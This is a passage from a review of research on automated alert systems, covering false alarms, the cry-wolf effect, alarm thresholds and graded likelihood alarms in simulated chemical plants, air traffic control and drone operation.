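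A similar reversal occurred in the simulated chemical plant that Manzey and colleagues had used, this time with 60 students who had no way to check an alarm. All the alarm systems had a d′ of 1.7, and 30% of the containers were bad. The low-threshold system had a PPV of 43% and the high-threshold system a PPV of 69%, so the first should have missed about one of the 30 bad containers in a block and the second about eight. Yet students with the high-threshold system left significantly fewer bad containers unrepaired. They acted on all of its alarms, while most students with the low-threshold system ignored a considerable share of theirs. Performance on the concurrent task, ordering chemicals, did not differ.

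The penalties in this experiment were the same for a missed bad container and a needless repair, so the formula would also have favoured the higher threshold. But it would not have predicted that the higher threshold would also reduce misses. The higher threshold may lose its advantage if operators can check the alerts. An operator of the invented sensor who checked every alert perfectly would find 48 targets with the low threshold and 25 with the high one. However, the low threshold would require more than 500 checks instead of about 70, and a gunner who also has to steer a robot may not have time for them.

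### A search for the cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers work for years with alerts that are often false, so studying them is a useful way to test whether laboratory results apply to professionals. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed radar tracks around 495 alerts that two aircraft were about to come too close. They classified each alert as true or false and used changes in the aircraft's paths to infer whether and when the controller had responded. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres.

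Controllers in the centres with the most false alerts responded to true alerts at least as quickly and as often as controllers elsewhere, which is evidence against a cry-wolf effect. These centres had more alerts that got no response, but the researchers found no evidence that those alerts were true. A conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, reports that centres with more false alerts also did not have more cases in which aircraft came too close.

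One reason may be that controllers did not depend on the alerts. The raw radar data were always in view and watching them was the controllers' main job, so they often saw a problem and changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. A gunner who is looking at a robot's video does not have this advantage. Wickens and colleagues also compared only a few centres, which may have differed in traffic, staffing or training as well as in false alerts. Their result is good evidence that frequent false alarms need not produce a cry-wolf effect, but weaker evidence about operators who look at the raw data only when an alert prompts them.

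Other alerts in air traffic control are false far more often. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for aircraft en route were nuisance alerts. They based this estimate partly on whether and when controllers responded, so it may include alerts that were correct but unnecessary. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in a West African system to be false. The finding of no cry-wolf effect when 45% of alerts were false may not apply when more than 99% are.

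### Graded alerts

An aid can also have two thresholds, a lower one for a warning that a target is possible and a higher one for an alarm that a target is likely. Researchers call such an aid a likelihood alarm.

In another experiment with the chemical plant, 60 participants used either an ordinary alarm or a graded one. Both flagged the same 68 of every 100 containers. The graded alarm showed 16 of these alerts as red alarms, 14 of which were true, and the other 52 as amber warnings. Half of the participants in each group could check a container before deciding.

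| Type of alert | Acted on, checking impossible | Checked first, checking possible | Acted on without a check, checking possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | about 70% | 92% | 1% |
| Graded system, red alarm | 99% | 37% | 63% |
| Graded system, amber warning | 31% | 92% | 1% |

Participants with the graded system responded very differently to its two levels, as its designers had hoped. When checking was impossible, they made fewer wrong decisions than participants with the ordinary alarm. When checking was possible, both groups made few wrong decisions, so grading had no effect on accuracy. Participants with the graded system also completed more orders, whether or not they could check (p = .011). The cry-wolf effect remained, but it now applied to the warnings, where ignoring an alert is less likely to mean missing a bad container.

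Other results are less favourable. Wickens and Colcombe's three-level traffic alert brought no overall benefit, perhaps because its middle level indicated a borderline distance rather than how likely the alert was to be correct. In the experiment that compared low and high thresholds, a three-level system was not significantly better than the ordinary low-threshold alarm. A four-level system was better, but the single high threshold outperformed both graded systems. Most participants with four levels ignored the lowest warning, and half treated the upper warning like an alarm, in effect turning the graded system into an ordinary one with a higher threshold.

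Rare targets would also make the top-level alarm less reliable. About 88% of the red alarms were true when 30% of the containers were bad. If only 5% were bad, slightly less than half of the red alarms would be true at the same threshold. A designer could restore their reliability by raising the second threshold, but fewer targets would then trigger a red alarm.

### Faster checks and better information

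Of these remedies, quick access to the raw data most clearly improves accuracy. In the experiment with graded and ordinary alarms, participants who could check the raw data made far fewer wrong decisions with both types. But checking took time, and they completed fewer orders (p = .046), as in Manzey and colleagues' earlier experiments.

In the chemical plant task, participants checked a container by counting coloured marks in a picture, and 16 marks meant that it was bad, so a check gave a definite answer. A drone operator, however, may be just as unsure after looking at a close-up of a hillside. The most helpful design would probably show the right part of the image with each alert, to save the operator from searching for it. That would shorten the checks after an alert, but it would not help the operator find targets when the aid gives no alert. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm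 systems in presence of alarm validity information*, by Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, reports two studies that combined graded alerts with access to raw data and examined how the results depended on the cost of a check and the mix of alert levels.

Telling operators which way an aid errs takes almost no effort, but it does not remove the harm. In the hard-gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, participants knew which error to expect, and false alarms still hurt their performance on both tasks.

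Giving operators numbers may help more than a general description, though the effects are mixed. Botzer and colleagues cite Papastavrou and Lehto's claim that operators comply more with alerts if they know the positive predictive value (PPV), because they then expect some false alerts and do not conclude that the aid is broken. Botzer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bliss in which people who knew the PPV were less likely to respond to every alarm. These findings could both be true if knowing the PPV discourages people both from ignoring the alerts and from responding to all of them. In Schuler's drone simulation, participants given such figures adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those who had to learn from experience.

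A PPV figure is also no longer accurate when the base rate changes. An operator who learns in training that 80% of alerts are true will be badly misled on a patrol where only 10% are true.

### Who should set the threshold?

Since the best threshold depends on the situation, an aid could let its operator adjust it. Botzer and colleagues tested how well people do this. In their first experiment, 72 engineering students set the threshold of an aid that marked products as faulty or intact, and could change it after every ten products. All knew how common faults were and what each outcome was worth. One group also saw the hit and false-alarm rates for their chosen threshold, another saw the predictive values, and the rest saw neither.

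None of the groups set the best threshold in this experiment or in a second one. Those who saw the predictive values came closest, which makes sense because few people can work out predictive values from hit and false-alarm rates in their heads. Botzer and colleagues describe earlier research by Lehto and colleagues, which found that people who adjusted a threshold themselves did nearly as well as people whose aid adjusted it automatically, although about 30% of their own adjustments were in the wrong direction.

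People also tend to adjust the threshold too little, so the one they set is less extreme than the best one. When targets are very rare, the best threshold is high, and an operator left to choose would probably set it too low and accept too many false alarms.

Another option is to fit the threshold to the operator's ability. Van Maanen, Lucassen and van Dongen, in *Adaptive Attention Allocation Support*, compared support systems that intervened more or less readily while people of differing competence identified ships and other contacts in a naval task. This approach is reasonable because someone who rarely overlooks a target has less need of an aid that alerts to every possible one. The operator's skill at the task is a better basis for the choice than a questionnaire on attentional control, because the evidence for the crossover in Chen and Terrence's experiment is weak.

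The case for fitting the threshold to the mission is stronger, because the formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the invented sensor is watching a road where one scene in 100 contains a target, and intelligence reports then suggest that the figure will be one in five on the next stretch. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold falls from 2.22 to 0.26, and the share of targets that the sensor finds rises from 28% to 92%. The operator would need to know about the change, because the chance that a scene with no alarm contains a target also rises, from 0.7% to 3.4%.
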